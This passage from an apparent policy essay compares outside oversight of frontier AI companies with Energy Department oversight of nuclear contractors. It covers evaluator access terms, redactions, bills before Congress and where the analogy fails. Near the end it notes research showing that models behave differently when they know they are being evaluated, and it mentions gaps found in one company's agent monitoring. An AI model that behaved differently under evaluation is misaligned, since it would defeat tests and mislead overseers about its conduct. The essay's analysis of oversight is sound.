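| Publication | No veto | Two public reports | Transluce controls the text, but cannot publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
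| Redactions | Anthropic can require some | OpenAI may request them for confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavorable | OpenAI may request them for non-public information |

METR's November reports show what such terms allow in practice. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative about how much AI was speeding up the company's research, saying that this evidence could help other AI developers. METR was free to disclose the redactions and to publish its main conclusions about risk, including a disagreement with the company. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe was low but finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Because of the redactions, readers have to take much of the reasoning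 on trust.

The terms at OpenAI are tighter. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo Research's rule that it may publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the groups seemed able to talk to employees at all, and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

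These limits matter because staff may know about problems that official reports leave out, as they did at the cleanup contractor N3B. An AI researcher might be reluctant to talk to an outsider if the company must confirm what they say before anyone can publish it.

Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI and will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It will also report which access requests OpenAI refused. Transluce says that its access is not "employee-like." Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thought it looked a lot like contract work.

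The bank comparison does not hold for authority. Gyges (2026) objects in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic can take away any power METR has over it, and that some METR staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies. A DOE field office, by contrast, has a contract that entitles it to records and lets the contracting officer stop dangerous work. METR's staff probably understand AI models better than many DOE officials understand plutonium processing, but they cannot order Anthropic to do anything. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) concedes that embedded evaluations may achieve little if companies give the findings little weight in their decisions.

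Evaluators without formal power can still find problems. In October 2026, METR reported finding gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its own AI agents.

### The bills before Congress

Congress could give outside evaluators legal authority. By early December 2026, its members had made three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI, none of which had become law, according to the publication Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models.

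The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It is the proposal closest to "eyes on, hands off," because the evaluators would watch the work without having to approve each part of it, though the government could also require limits on how fast models' capabilities grow. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require an official's approval before a company releases an advanced model, which resembles transactional control. But releasing a model is a major and infrequent decision, so the approval would be more like DOE's critical decisions on large construction projects than its approval of conference trips.

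Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Anthropic circulated its own draft, which leaked in October. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, describes Anthropic's draft as a variation on the FRONTIER Act and says the draft is stronger in some ways, weaker in others, and would override a good deal of state law.

DOE's experience suggests a different danger for each approach. Evaluators inside companies could end up like the officials at Y-12, who knew of faults but believed they could not intervene, unless Congress specifies what evaluators should do when they find a problem and who must act on it. Requiring approval before release gives officials clear power to refuse, but it may come too late. The fourth incident that Anthropic found occurred during a test of an early version of a model. A rule about release would not have covered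 that test, and it would not cover a company's internal use of unreleased models.

Both approaches would also need experts whom the government struggles to hire. Without them, evaluators would end up checking paperwork, and approvals would depend on the company's own evidence. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not start for 18 months. That would give the regulator some time to recruit but would leave at least one more generation of models outside its oversight.

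### Where the comparison can mislead

DOE's record could make an AI laboratory look easier to control than it would be. No private company competes with Los Alamos to make plutonium pits, but a public AI laboratory would compete with companies for chips and staff. Even perfect control of that laboratory would give the government no more power over those companies than it has now. Theft would also be harder to undo, because a copied model may already be on computers in several countries, whereas guards can, at least in principle, recover stolen uranium.

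The record could also make control look harder than it would be. Much of DOE's trouble comes from old contaminated buildings and nuclear construction projects that cost billions of dollars, and a center like the one the federation proposes would have neither. It would have more in common with Lincoln Laboratory, which the Air Force oversaw much more lightly. A new sponsor could write its contract without decades of accumulated rules and avoid NNSA's mistake of scaling back its own oversight checks before it had reliable information to replace them.

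AI models are easier to test than weapons plants in one important way because they can be copied. Officials could give a copy to a second team and have it repeat the operator's tests. A different result would be evidence of a problem, even if the officials didn't understand everything the operator had done. But Apollo Research and OpenAI have shown that a model's awareness of being evaluated affects how it behaves, so the second team could get the same misleading result. Similarly, a second inspector would have learned little from testing the Y-12 guards who had already seen the test.
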